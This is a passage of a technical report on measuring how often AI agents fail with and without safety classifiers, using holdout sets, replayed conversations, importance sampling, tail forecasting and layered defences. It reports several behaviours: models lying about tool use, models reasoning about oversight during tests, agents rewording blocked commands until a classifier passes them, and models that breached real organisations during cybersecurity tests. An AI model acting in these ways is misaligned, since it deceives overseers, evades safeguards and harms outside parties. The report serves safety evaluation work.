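Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues applied this to a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition in pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. They assumed 80,000 pregnancies a year and an update every five years, or about 400,000 pregnancies per update. The best holdout size was 10,271 (90% interval 8,103–12,438), about 2.6% of the total. A second method, which assumes less about how accuracy improves with more data, gave 13,313. They lacked the original patient data, so they estimated that improvement from synthetic data designed to resemble it. They advise choosing a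 holdout that is slightly too large rather than too small, because harm can rise much faster below the best size than above it.

The harm to the women held out would be small. The paper's two slightly different estimates of the risk without a score imply about 16 or 32 extra cases of pre-eclampsia in the holdout set, compared with about 8,200 cases in the whole population.

### Running the same task with and without intervention

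A customer's task happens once, but a benchmark task can run twice. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, used this to test a *critic*, a model that watches an AI agent and intervenes when it predicts failure. The critic either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or left the action in place and added a warning. The researchers, from the AI company Writer, ran each task with and without the critic and calculated:

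- p, the share of tasks that the agent failed without the critic;
- r, the recovery rate, or the share of those failures that became successes with the critic;
- d, the disruption rate, or the share of the original successes that became failures with the critic.

The critic changes the success rate by pr − (1 − p)d. This is positive when p is above the break-even level

p* = d/(r + d).

In a pilot with 50 simulated household tasks, the agent failed 89% of the time without the critic. The recovery rate was 12% and the disruption rate 56%, which put p* at 82%. The failure rate was above p*, so the rule predicted that the critic would help. In the full test of 202 tasks, the best version raised the success rate by 2.8 percentage points, from 5.8% to 8.6%.

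On questions that required combining several facts, the critic never helped. One agent's success rate fell from 64% to about 38%, even though the critic predicted failure well, scoring 0.94 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. Another agent succeeded 57% of the time alone, 51% with the critic, and 49% when interrupted equally often at random. Most of the damage therefore came from interrupting the agent at all. A safeguard that detects failures accurately can still cause new ones, and counting those requires running cases without it.

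Within a pilot, the break-even rule adds nothing to a comparison of recoveries and disruptions, because p exceeds p* exactly when recoveries outnumber disruptions. The pilot's percentages are consistent with 150 pairs of runs that included 16 recoveries and 9 disruptions. If the critic made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The rule would be more useful if r and d could be applied to tasks with a different failure rate, but Vasudev and colleagues have not tested this and think it would probably be unreliable.

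Some recoveries and disruptions are also due to chance. If an agent succeeds at random on half its attempts, two runs without any critic will appear to show recovery and disruption rates of 50% each. These cancel out in the overall change, but they make r and d misleading by themselves. Running each task twice without the critic would show how often outcomes differ by chance. Vasudev and colleagues measured task completion, not harm, so none of their figures is a harmful-failure rate.

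### Who bears the harm

If the coding company released 5% of its stopped actions on live systems, it would add about eight failures a month to the 34 that already escape. Users would suffer nearly a quarter more harm so that the company could estimate a rate. Random release is also harder to justify than a clinical trial, because the company believes its classifier protects users, while doctors in a trial are supposed to be unsure which treatment is better.

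Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, make this point about holdout sets, but argue that the alternatives are harmful too, because a score that nobody can update properly will become less accurate for every patient. They consider a holdout set defensible for SPARRA, a Scottish score that predicts emergency hospital admission within a year, because general practitioners use many other sources of information and any harm is likely to be small and delayed. They reject one for the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff every 15 minutes about patients who may be developing sepsis, because withholding a warning could quickly kill someone and the patients may be too ill to consent.

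Asking for volunteers solves part of the ethical problem, but volunteers may be as unrepresentative as the users who choose to bypass permission checks. Volunteers can accept the risk of losing their own files, but they can't consent for other people, such as customers whose passwords an agent might leak.

In Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues' formula, setting k₁ to infinity covers cases in which no withholding is acceptable. The coding company could do this for only some kinds of action. Suppose it never releases commands that delete backups or send credentials, and that these account for 40 of the 166 stopped failures. The released actions would then give an unbiased estimate of the other 126, but no information about the 40. The company should publish the excluded categories with its estimate and bound their failures separately. It must also fix the exclusions before the random draw, because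 the chance of release is no longer known if an engineer can veto a release that looks alarming.

Attackers can keep trying until the safeguard is withheld. If each session has a 5% chance of running without it, someone who opens 20 sessions has a 64% chance of getting at least one that does. Withholding the safeguard from live cases is easiest to defend when the possible harm is accidental and reversible, and affects only users who have agreed to the risk and whom the company can compensate. For other harms, the company needs other evidence.

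### Substitutes for live release

Running the actions in an isolated copy of the real systems avoids most of the harm, and the weights are still known if the company chooses the actions at random. The estimate is biased if the copy doesn't respond as the real systems would. If only 80% of real failures do visible damage in the copy, the estimate falls from 166 to 133. The company can check for this by replaying escaped failures that it knows did harm, though these may be easier to reproduce than the rest.

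The company could also let its classifier score low-severity actions without stopping them. It would then see the outcome of every such action, including those the classifier would have stopped. But applying the result to severe actions assumes that the classifier is equally accurate for both. It might be right in 2% of the cases where it tries to protect a temporary file and 30% of those where it tries to protect a database. Using the low-severity results for severe actions would then badly underestimate their failures.

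Delaying the intervention is useful when an action takes time to do harm. The company could hold an email for ten minutes without telling the agent, instead of blocking it at once. If the agent notices its mistake and cancels the email, the company learns that the email didn't need to be blocked. The company still has to judge the emails that the agent didn't cancel, because some were harmless and a user might have caught others later. Counting them all as failures would overestimate the failure rate. A longer delay reveals more, but it also raises the chance of real harm for actions that can't be held safely.

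When a safeguard is new, the company can introduce it to teams at different times, in random order. Chislett and colleagues cite a Welsh trial that used this approach to introduce a model for predicting emergency admissions. Teams still waiting for the safeguard show the failure rate without it, and every team eventually receives it. The company should compare teams in the same month, since the agent may improve during the rollout. With only ten teams, one with unusually fragile systems could distort the result, and teams that already have the safeguard may pass on lessons to those that don't. The estimate also goes out of date when the agent changes, and withdrawing the safeguard to repeat the exercise would raise the ethical objections again.

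Actions that score just below the classifier's threshold can suggest what those just above it would have done, without deliberately withholding the safeguard. An action that scores 0.799 and runs is probably similar to one that scores 0.801 and is stopped. This only works near the threshold, because the most dangerous actions score far above it. If 0.3% of actions just below the threshold are failures, applying that rate to all 4,165 stops gives about 12 failures instead of 166. The comparison also fails if the agent rewords blocked commands until they pass, since the actions just below the threshold would then include unusually many failures.

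During an accidental outage, the company can briefly observe the system without its safeguard, as long as actions continue to run while the classifier is down. In a three-hour outage, the coding agent would take about 4,200 actions, with 0.8 failures on average, so the company would need about 90 hours of outages to see 25 failures. Outages also don't happen at random. If the classifier fails mainly when traffic is heavy, the actions during an outage may come from larger or more hurried jobs than usual. If a faulty update disables both the classifier and some of the agent's tools, the agent may fail more often for reasons unrelated to the missing safeguard, or do so little that it rarely fails.

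## Testing without the safeguard and forecasting rarer failures

A company that can't let actions blocked by the safeguard go ahead can still test its AI system away from users, with the safeguard switched off. It can give the system messages from past use or put it in invented situations. It then has to work out how often the failures it sees would happen in real use. If a failure is too rare to show up in any practical test, the company has to make it more common during the test or extrapolate from milder cases to estimate its rate.

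### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI reuses past messages in a method it calls Deployment Simulation, in which a new model answers messages that people originally sent to an older one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe five steps:

1. Draw a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
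2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the new replies automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.
4. Have another model check every reply for each known kind of misbehaviour. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, check real conversations with the new model in the same way, and compare the rates.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covers about 1.3 million conversations from four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from harassment to lying about the use of tools. They fixed their final forecasts for the newest model, GPT-5.4, after its release but before looking at the outcomes. Across all the models, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5.

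Williams and colleagues compared Deployment Simulation with Challenging Prompts, an existing OpenAI test made up of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave. In 13 cases, both methods could make a prediction and the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. Deployment Simulation got the direction of change right in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). In three of its six misses, Challenging Prompts had produced no extremist replies from either model, so it could not predict a change. With smaller changes included, Deployment Simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

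A much simpler forecast, that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as the previous model, predicted the rates themselves about as well as Deployment Simulation did. Deployment Simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, by an amount well within chance. It was closer in 8 of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But nobody knows in advance which rates will change, and a forecast of no change is bound to do badly in categories chosen because their rates changed.

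Deployment Simulation's largest error was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a better guess. The forecast for lying about tools was much closer, at 198 cases per 100,000 replies against an actual rate of 207, up from 65 for the previous model.

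To find the source of such errors, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and messages were the same as in real use, any remaining difference had to come from the replay environment. They found that the environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

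OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 replies would contain one case on average and none 37% of the time. The coding company's failures are more common, and replaying 200,000 of its actions with the classifier off would produce about 40 failures. A replay of that size would have only about a 2% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million actions.

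Agents are harder to replay than chatbots because their actions depend on files, websites and other tools that have changed since the original session. Running an untested agent on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools' responses in about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. They gave it the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. A model asked to tell the imitated sessions from the real ones was wrong 11.6% of the time when the imitator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A convincing imitation could still be wrong about whether a particular command does damage, but when GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour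 were also similar to those in the originals.

### Which safeguards were running

A replay can estimate either the unprotected rate or the residual rate, depending on whether the safeguard is on. If the coding company replays its million actions with the classifier off, it should find about 200 failures, compared with the 34 that get past the classifier in live use. If the company mistakes this difference for a forecasting error and divides its later forecasts by six, it will make a correct estimate of the unprotected rate too low by a factor of six.

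Williams and colleagues do not say which safeguards were active in the replay or in the live product. They graded both sets of replies the same way, but a filter that blocked replies in only one setting would make the rates differ even if the model behaved identically in both. Such a difference could explain some of the error they attribute to the replay environment.

Safeguards can also distort the sample of messages used for testing, and switching them off during the test doesn't correct this. Suppose the coding company replays only the 995,835 actions that the classifier allowed, and a new version of the agent fails at exactly the same points as the old one. Even with the classifier off, the company will measure 34 failures per million, because the other 166 failure points are missing from the sample.

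Deployment Simulation may be less affected by this because it samples user messages instead of completed replies. A message can remain in the records even if a filter blocked the answer. But if the filter ended the conversation, the messages that would have followed don't exist, and Williams and colleagues do not say whether they sampled blocked conversations. They also excluded Temporary Chats, conversations with file attachments, and conversations from business accounts or from users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. If people with harmful aims tend to choose Temporary Chats, the replay will underestimate how often the model helps them.

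The coding company can avoid most of this problem by saving the full context whenever the safeguard stops an action, and replaying stopped and allowed actions at the same rate. Or it could replay a larger share of the stopped actions and give each a smaller weight, as in a stratified audit.

### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers cannot replay OpenAI's private records, so Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tested WildChat as a public substitute. WildChat contains conversations from 2023 and 2024 with people who received free access to ChatGPT models and agreed to share what they wrote. Sheahan and Carroll had five newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour with those in real use.

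About 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. In Williams and colleagues' version of the comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, and those from recent private conversations by 1.75. Sheahan and Carroll found much larger errors for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents, such as misrepresenting completed work. WildChat contains mostly short chats, so it offers few chances to observe these kinds of misbehaviour.

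Sheahan and Carroll measured both sets of rates with all of OpenAI's safety measures running, so their test estimates the residual rate and does not show how safe the models would be without those measures.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) note in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* that the current public release of WildChat leaves out toxic conversations. That release contains 837,989 conversations, whereas an earlier version contained 1,039,785. An evaluator who replays the current release is likely to underestimate harms that mostly begin with toxic messages, even with every filter on the model switched off.

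### Invented situations with the safeguards off

Testers can also switch off the safeguards and put a model in situations designed to make it fail. This can reveal dangerous behaviour that ordinary use would rarely bring out. But the result is a failure rate within the test situation, and converting it into a rate per use requires knowing how often that situation arises. If situation s makes up a share w_s of real use and the model fails in it with probability r_s, the unprotected rate is

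w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + …

Suppose the coding company builds a scenario in which its agent is tempted to delete a customer's backups, and the agent does so in 30% of runs with the classifier off. This adds 3 failures per million actions if one real action in 100,000 presents the same temptation, and 300 if one in 1,000 does. More runs of the scenario would make the 30% estimate more precise but would not help the company choose between 3 and 300.

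OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.4 show how much the conversion from test rates to real-use rates can vary. The table compares the rate of unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts with the rate of unsafe replies in real use.

| Kind of content | Unsafe replies to Challenging Prompts | Rate in real use, per 100,000 replies | Test rate divided by real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
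| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

Dividing every test rate by the same number to estimate rates in real use would put the categories in the wrong order. Violent content was more common than sexual content in the test, but only one-eighth as common in real use. GPT-5.4 produced no unsafe replies to the test prompts about non-violent wrongdoing, although about one in 9,000 of its replies to real users was unsafe in that category.

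Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether its own conversations came from tests or real use. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of conventional evaluations. GPT-5.2 also reasoned about how it was being overseen in 62% of runs of one set of tests for deceptive behaviour, but in only 0.12% of real conversations. A failure rate measured in such tests may therefore be wrong even for the situation they are supposed to represent.

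Invented situations are more useful for measuring a safeguard. If the company runs the backup scenario 1,000 times with the classifier off and finds 300 deletions, then runs it 1,000 times with the classifier on and finds 51, the classifier prevented about 83% of deletions. That comparison doesn't depend on how often the scenario arises, although the classifier may do better or worse on other kinds of failure.

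### Making rare failures more common

Even the right mix of situations is little help if a model fails once in a million attempts. *Importance sampling* makes the failures more common by a known amount and then corrects for it. For a given prompt, let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives reply x, and let h(x) be 1 if the reply is harmful and 0 if not. Let q(x) be the probability that a deliberately unsafe copy gives the same reply. The original model's chance of a harmful reply is

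P(harm) = Σ p(x)h(x) = Σ q(x) × [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x).

The analyst can therefore draw k replies from the unsafe copy and estimate the original model's risk as

(1/k) × Σ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)] × h(xᵢ).

Suppose the original model gives harmful replies to a prompt once in 10,000 attempts and the unsafe copy does so 20% of the time. Of 500 replies from the copy, about 100 will be harmful. If the copy makes every harmful reply 2,000 times as likely, each counts as 1/2,000 of a harmful reply, and the estimated rate for the original model is (100/2,000)/500, or one in 10,000. About 95% of the time, 500 replies from the original model would include no harmful ones. Matching the precision of this importance-sampling estimate would take about 1.25 million replies from the original model.

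The real advantage is smaller because the copy makes some harmful replies much more likely than others. Suppose half of the original model's harmful replies are of a kind that the copy produces only once in 100,000 attempts. In 99.5% of tests with 500 replies, the analyst will see none of these and estimate about half the true risk. In the rest, one such reply, with a weight of 5, will raise the estimate to about 100 times the true risk. The estimate is right on average, but most tests underestimate the risk and give no sign of a problem.

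Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, build the unsafe copy by *steering*. They compare the model's internal activity on safe and unsafe examples, then add the average difference to the model's activity while it generates text. To keep the copy close to the original, they can blend the two models' predictions or switch to the original after the first few words. They use a tenth of the prompts to choose settings that give stable estimates.

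The method was tested on 313 harmful requests and five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when it gave only its most likely reply to each. When it answered each request 10,000 times, it complied at least once with 74% of them. Importance sampling produced estimates of each request's risk similar to those from 10,000 ordinary replies, with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. 500 samples were enough to estimate a risk of about one in 10,000.

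Much smaller estimates are hard to check. For one request, Angell and colleagues put the risk from the model Phi-4 at five in a trillion, which is too small to check with 10,000 ordinary replies. Small changes in wording also had large effects on the estimates. They had another model reword each of 309 requests in 25 ways, without trying to trick the model being tested. For one request, Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful reply rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the riskiest rewording.

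The coding company could use importance sampling to estimate both the unprotected rate and the residual rate. If its classifier would stop 83 of the 100 equally weighted harmful replies in the earlier example, the unprotected risk is 100 per million and the residual risk is 17 per million. To get a rate for real use, the company would also have to average over its users' prompts. It needs a reliable judge of harm, and access to the model's internal workings to steer it. Angell and colleagues tested only single replies. For longer tasks, they propose multiplying the weights across turns and simulating the user.

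Importance sampling can also search for rare prompts instead of rare replies, but the search may find nothing. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied how often random text would lead a small model to choose a particular next word. For probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, such searches often gave an estimate of exactly zero.

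Parulekar and Liu instead use *multilevel splitting*, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. Let s be a score that rises as the model gets closer to failure, and let L₁, L₂ and so on be increasing levels, ending at failure. Then

P(failure) = P(s ≥ L₁) × P(s ≥ L₂ given s ≥ L₁) × …

The analyst starts with many cases, discards those below the first level, makes varied copies of the rest, and repeats this for each higher level. If a tenth of the cases pass each of nine levels, the estimated probability is one in a billion, though each step only has to measure a one-in-ten event. Parulekar and Liu vary the model's internal activity instead of the text, so an error in their fitted description of normal activity will bias their estimate.

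They also show that the best method depends on whether overestimates or underestimates matter more. When they penalised both about equally, splitting beat the strongest existing method on two of three small models and roughly tied on the third. The existing method tended to overestimate, so it could do better when they penalised underestimates more heavily. A company deciding whether to remove a safeguard might reasonably prefer the existing method.

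### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolate from a small test to the much larger number of prompts that a model will receive after release. They first estimate p, the probability that the model fails on a given prompt, for every prompt in the test. Even if the model never fails during the test, some prompts will come closer than others. They then convert each probability to a score,

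ψ = −log(−log p),

which spreads very small probabilities over a wide range. A probability of 0.06% has a score of −2, for example, and 37% has a score of 0.

Let S(ψ) be the share of prompts with scores above ψ. For a broad class of distributions, including the normal distribution, extreme value theory implies that S falls roughly exponentially beyond a high threshold u:

S(u + t) ≈ S(u) × e^(−t/σ),

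where σ measures how slowly it falls. Taking logarithms gives a straight line,

log S(ψ) = aψ + b,

with a = −1/σ. If Q(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then S(Q(n)) is 1/n, and so

Q(n) = −(log n + b)/a.

Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. They call this the *Gumbel-tail method*, after the distribution that the maximum of many such scores approaches.

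Suppose one in 1,000 of the coding company's prompts scores above −2.0 and one in 10,000 scores above −1.5. The share of prompts above a given score falls tenfold for every half-point increase in that score, which gives a ≈ −4.6 and b ≈ −16.1. The last three rows of the table are extrapolations.

| Share of prompts with a higher score | Score | Probability of failure at that score |
|---|---|---|
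| 1 in 1,000 | −2.0 | 0.06% |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | −0.5 | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 0 | 37% |

The company would therefore expect one prompt in 10 million to make the agent fail at least 37% of the time, although its test contained no prompt nearly that risky. This 37% is the risk from a single prompt, not the failure rate of the whole system. If the agent answers each prompt once, the riskiest thousandth of prompts would produce about 5.5 failures per million prompts. About 60% of those failures would come from prompts rarer than one in 10,000, but only about 1% from prompts with a failure probability above 37%. The estimate of the overall rate therefore depends more on the line's accuracy for moderately rare prompts than for the very rarest.

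Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel-tail method on Claude models, using prompts that another model wrote to obtain instructions for making dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method of fitting a normal distribution to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel-tail method.

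### How a filter lowers the forecast

The forecast assumes that the test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues suggest taking test prompts from logs of past use, but if a filter has already removed the most dangerous prompts, the logs lack the tail of the distribution that the method needs.

Suppose the coding company adds a filter that blocks suspicious prompts before the agent sees them. It stops half the prompts with scores above −2.0 and 90% of those with scores above −1.5. Of the prompts that get through, one in 2,000 now scores above −2.0 and one in 100,000 scores above −1.5. The share falls 50-fold instead of tenfold for each half-point increase in score, so the line reaches a score of 0 at one prompt in 12.5 billion instead of one in 10 million. For the riskiest prompt in 10 million, the forecast failure probability drops from 37% to about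 8%.

The lower forecast may be reasonable while the filter stays in place, but it gives little information about what would happen without the filter. The company could not detect this problem from the fit, because two lines with different slopes can fit equally well.

A filter with a fixed cutoff distorts the forecast even more. If it blocked every prompt with a score above −1.5, the ten highest remaining scores in a test of 100,000 prompts would all lie between about −1.65 and −1.5. A line through them would be so steep that it would predict a score of 0 for fewer than one prompt in a trillion. To forecast the unprotected rate, the company has to score prompts before the filter removes any. It can do this without showing anyone the agent's replies.

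### When the forecast is too low

Forecasts can be too low even when nobody has filtered the prompts. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the Gumbel-tail method on toxic prompts from WildChat, scoring each by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. They used 44 prompts at a time to forecast the highest probability in larger sets. For each of the eleven models, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters, the median forecast was too low for at least one set size. At each model's worst set size, the true highest probability was between 5 and 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

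Schwarzer and Niekum trace errors in the forecast to several causes. Chance affects which scores make the top ten, which usually makes the forecast slightly too high. The true relationship may also not be a straight line. If dangerous prompts become rare more slowly than the line implies, the forecast will be too low.

The forecast can also be too low because the test contains no examples of a rare but dangerous kind of prompt. If this kind makes up a share ε of all prompts, the chance that it is missing from m test prompts but present among N later ones is

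(1 − ε)^m × [1 − (1 − ε)^N].

If one prompt in 100,000 is of this kind, there is about a 90% chance that a test of 10,000 prompts contains none and a million prompts in later use contain at least one. If a filter removes these prompts from the test data but not from later use, the chance is nearly 100%. A general check that the test prompts resemble real ones would not help, because two sets of scores can be almost identical overall and still differ by any amount at the extreme, as Schwarzer and Niekum prove.

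Whether forecasts are too high or too low depends on what the analyst measures. In the main comparison, the average forecast was too high for four of five other scores for WildChat conversations, a set that included reply length and a classifier's toxicity rating of the text. A fixed safety margin added to every forecast would therefore be too small in some cases and unnecessary in others.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model so that its worst failures become easier to predict. They repeatedly split a large collection of prompts into a small test set and a larger set that stands in for real use. They then adjust the model to reduce the forecast's error, using only changes that should also make individual prompts less risky. In a game where a language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared error about 60-fold, or the error itself about 8-fold. In a simulated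 maze with rare traps, it cut the squared error 14-fold, or the error itself about 4-fold, but ordinary training to perform better in the maze did about as well.

Both settings were artificial, with a rare kind of danger that the test set usually missed. On real toxic prompts, one attempt at the training improved the forecasts but damaged the models so badly that they answered ordinary questions mostly with asterisks. A later, gentler version cut the squared error to about a third and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 sets of prompts.

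The training also changes the failure rate being forecast. In the password game, it lowered the highest probability of a leak by about 40 orders of magnitude, so an accurate forecast for the trained model can't be used to estimate the risk from the original. A model could also learn to reveal the password later in its reply, where the score would not detect it. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of several larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 of its replies and the trained model in none.

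They also tried the password game with only the mildest kind of attack in the test sets and harsher kinds in the larger sets. The test sets then resembled a log from which a filter had removed the harsher attacks. Training cut the squared error by a factor of 59, nearly as much as before, but it required examples of the harsher attacks, which a company would not have if its filter discarded blocked prompts.

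## Combining the estimates and keeping them current

The coding company now has several partial measurements: engineers' labels, replays, counts from its logs and a test of its classifier. To base a decision on them, it has to combine them into one rate, work out how uncertain that rate is, and notice when it goes out of date.

### Carrying the uncertainty through

Suppose engineers mark 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen stops as dangerous. People who know the users' systems then examine those 50 closely and conclude that 40 would have done harm. In a separate test, the classifier caught 43 of 52 failures.

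| Input | Evidence | Best estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, N | Counted | 1,000,000 | |
| Stops, S | Counted | 4,165 | |
| Share of stops that look dangerous, d | 50 of 1,000 | 5.0% | 3.8–6.5% |
| Chance that a dangerous-looking stop would have done harm, h | 40 of 50 | 80% | 67–89% |
| Catch rate, c | 43 of 52 | 83% | 70–91% |

The unprotected rate is

p = S × d × h / (c × N),

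and the expected number of escapes in the next N′ actions is

N′ × p × (1 − c).

The best estimates give 201 failures per million actions, of which 34 escape the safeguards. Combining the extremes of every range would put the unprotected rate between about 120 and 340 per million. That range is too wide, because the three inputs are unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction.

*Monte Carlo simulation* avoids this. The analyst draws a random value for each uncertain input from a distribution that reflects the evidence for it, calculates the result, and repeats this many thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results runs from about 145 to 280 for the unprotected rate, and from about 16 to 75 for the expected escapes. Each repetition has to use the same catch rate in both formulas. A low catch rate raises both the estimated number of failures and the share that escapes, so an analyst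 who draws the catch rate and the miss rate separately will get too narrow a range for the escapes.

Fixing one input at a time shows how much each contributes to the spread. The approximate shares of the variance, on a logarithmic scale, are:

| Source of uncertainty | Unprotected rate | Expected escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Share of stops that look dangerous | 68% | 12% |
| Chance that they would have done harm | 18% | 3% |
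| Catch rate | 14% | 85% |

The company should therefore decide which rate it needs before it pays for more data. Labelling every stop would greatly improve the estimate of the unprotected rate but narrow the range for escapes only from 16–75 to 16–71. Testing the classifier on 500 failures instead of 52 would narrow that range to about 23–50.

Carmakers use the same approach. Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, describe how BMW assessed a system that drives by itself in motorway traffic jams. In a simplified example, they simulate 100,000 encounters with a vehicle that partly blocks the lane. The chance of an injury above a given severity is 5.6 in 100,000 per encounter. At 0.02 encounters per hour, this gives 1.1 such injuries per million hours, about ten times the acceptable level. The simulated injuries occur mostly at high speed,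 and more accurate braking would hardly reduce them, so the remedy is to limit how much faster the car may go than traffic in the next lane.

Werling and colleagues give the injury estimate a margin of 1.1 in 100,000, which covers only the randomness of the simulation. Running more simulated encounters would shrink that margin but would not make the inputs more accurate.

### When safeguards miss the same failures

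Suppose the company adds a second safeguard that catches 90% of failures overall. *Defence in depth*, the use of several layers of protection, is attractive because, as *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) argues, no single safety technique is reliable enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets out the usual arithmetic. If layers with miss rates m₁, m₂ and so on fail independently, the share of attacks that gets past all of them is

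m₁ × m₂ × …

For the coding company this is 0.17 × 0.10, or 1.7%, which leaves 3.4 escapes out of 200 failures. But the second safeguard may struggle with the same failures as the first:

| | Second safeguard catches | Second safeguard misses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier catches | 163 | 3 | 166 |
| Classifier misses | 17 | 17 | 34 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The second safeguard still catches 90% of all failures, but only half of those that reach it, so 17 escape. Given only the two overall miss rates, the number of escapes could be anywhere from 0 to 20.

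Testing the second safeguard on actions that the classifier blocked would make the forecast worse. The second safeguard catches 98% of those failures, so the company would expect 0.6 escapes instead of 17. The company has to test it on failures that the classifier missed. If the company collects 20 of these and the second safeguard catches ten, the forecast is 17 escapes, with a range of about 7 to 42. The classifier misses 17% of failures, so the company needs a test set of nearly 120 failures to find 20 that it misses.

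The correlation of 0.60 between the two safeguards' misses in the table is realistic. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) describes an earlier test of seven defences against attempts to make a language model break its rules. Misses were positively correlated in all 15 measurable pairs, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75, and more attacks got through than expected from multiplying the defences' miss rates.

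Almost all of that correlation disappeared when the researchers compared attacks of similar difficulty. A mix of easy and hard failures is enough to make multiplying the miss rates give too low an estimate. Suppose 160 of the 200 failures are easy to catch and each safeguard misses 1% of them, while 40 are hard and each safeguard misses half. If the misses are independent within each group, about 10 failures escape both safeguards. Each safeguard misses 10.8% of the failures overall, so multiplying the two rates predicts that only about 2.3 escape.

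Using different developers or different models helps less than it would if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which programs that people had written independently failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain. It also reports a newer study, not yet peer reviewed, in which twelve AI models wrote programs for 224 problems. A majority vote among five of the programs gave less than half the improvement that independent failures would have allowed.

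*SAGE* (2026) proves that if a share γ of failures gets past every layer for a common reason, such as shared training data, adding more layers cannot bring the guaranteed miss rate below γ. With γ at 5%, ten of the company's 200 failures would escape no matter how many similar classifiers it added.

A common cause can also be too rare to appear in a test. Werling and colleagues give the example of a car that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss the pedestrian zero, one and two times respectively. Allowing for the small sample, their estimated miss rates are about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the misses are independent, the car fails to brake about once in 91,000 encounters, and demonstrating that by testing the whole car would take around 100 times as much data. But suppose that conditions blind all three sensors in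 one encounter in 10,000. The true failure rate is then about ten times the estimate, and 90% of tests with 1,000 encounters would include no such case.

### Protection that was assumed but absent

A safeguard may also not be running. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three such cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Its models were being tested on breaking into simulated computer systems. Hamit (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that the models were told in their prompts that there was no internet access, but that a configuration error had left a connection open. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner.

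In six runs, the models gained access to the real systems of three organisations. Two of the organisations had not noticed until Anthropic contacted them. Anthropic says in a later assessment that the safeguards on its released products would have added a layer of defence that was missing in these incidents.

Anthropic found the six runs by reviewing 141,006 runs, but 6/141,006 is not the isolation's miss rate. Calculating that rate would require the number of runs in which a model tried to reach an outside system. The runs were also not independent trials, because one configuration error can expose every run that uses the same environment.

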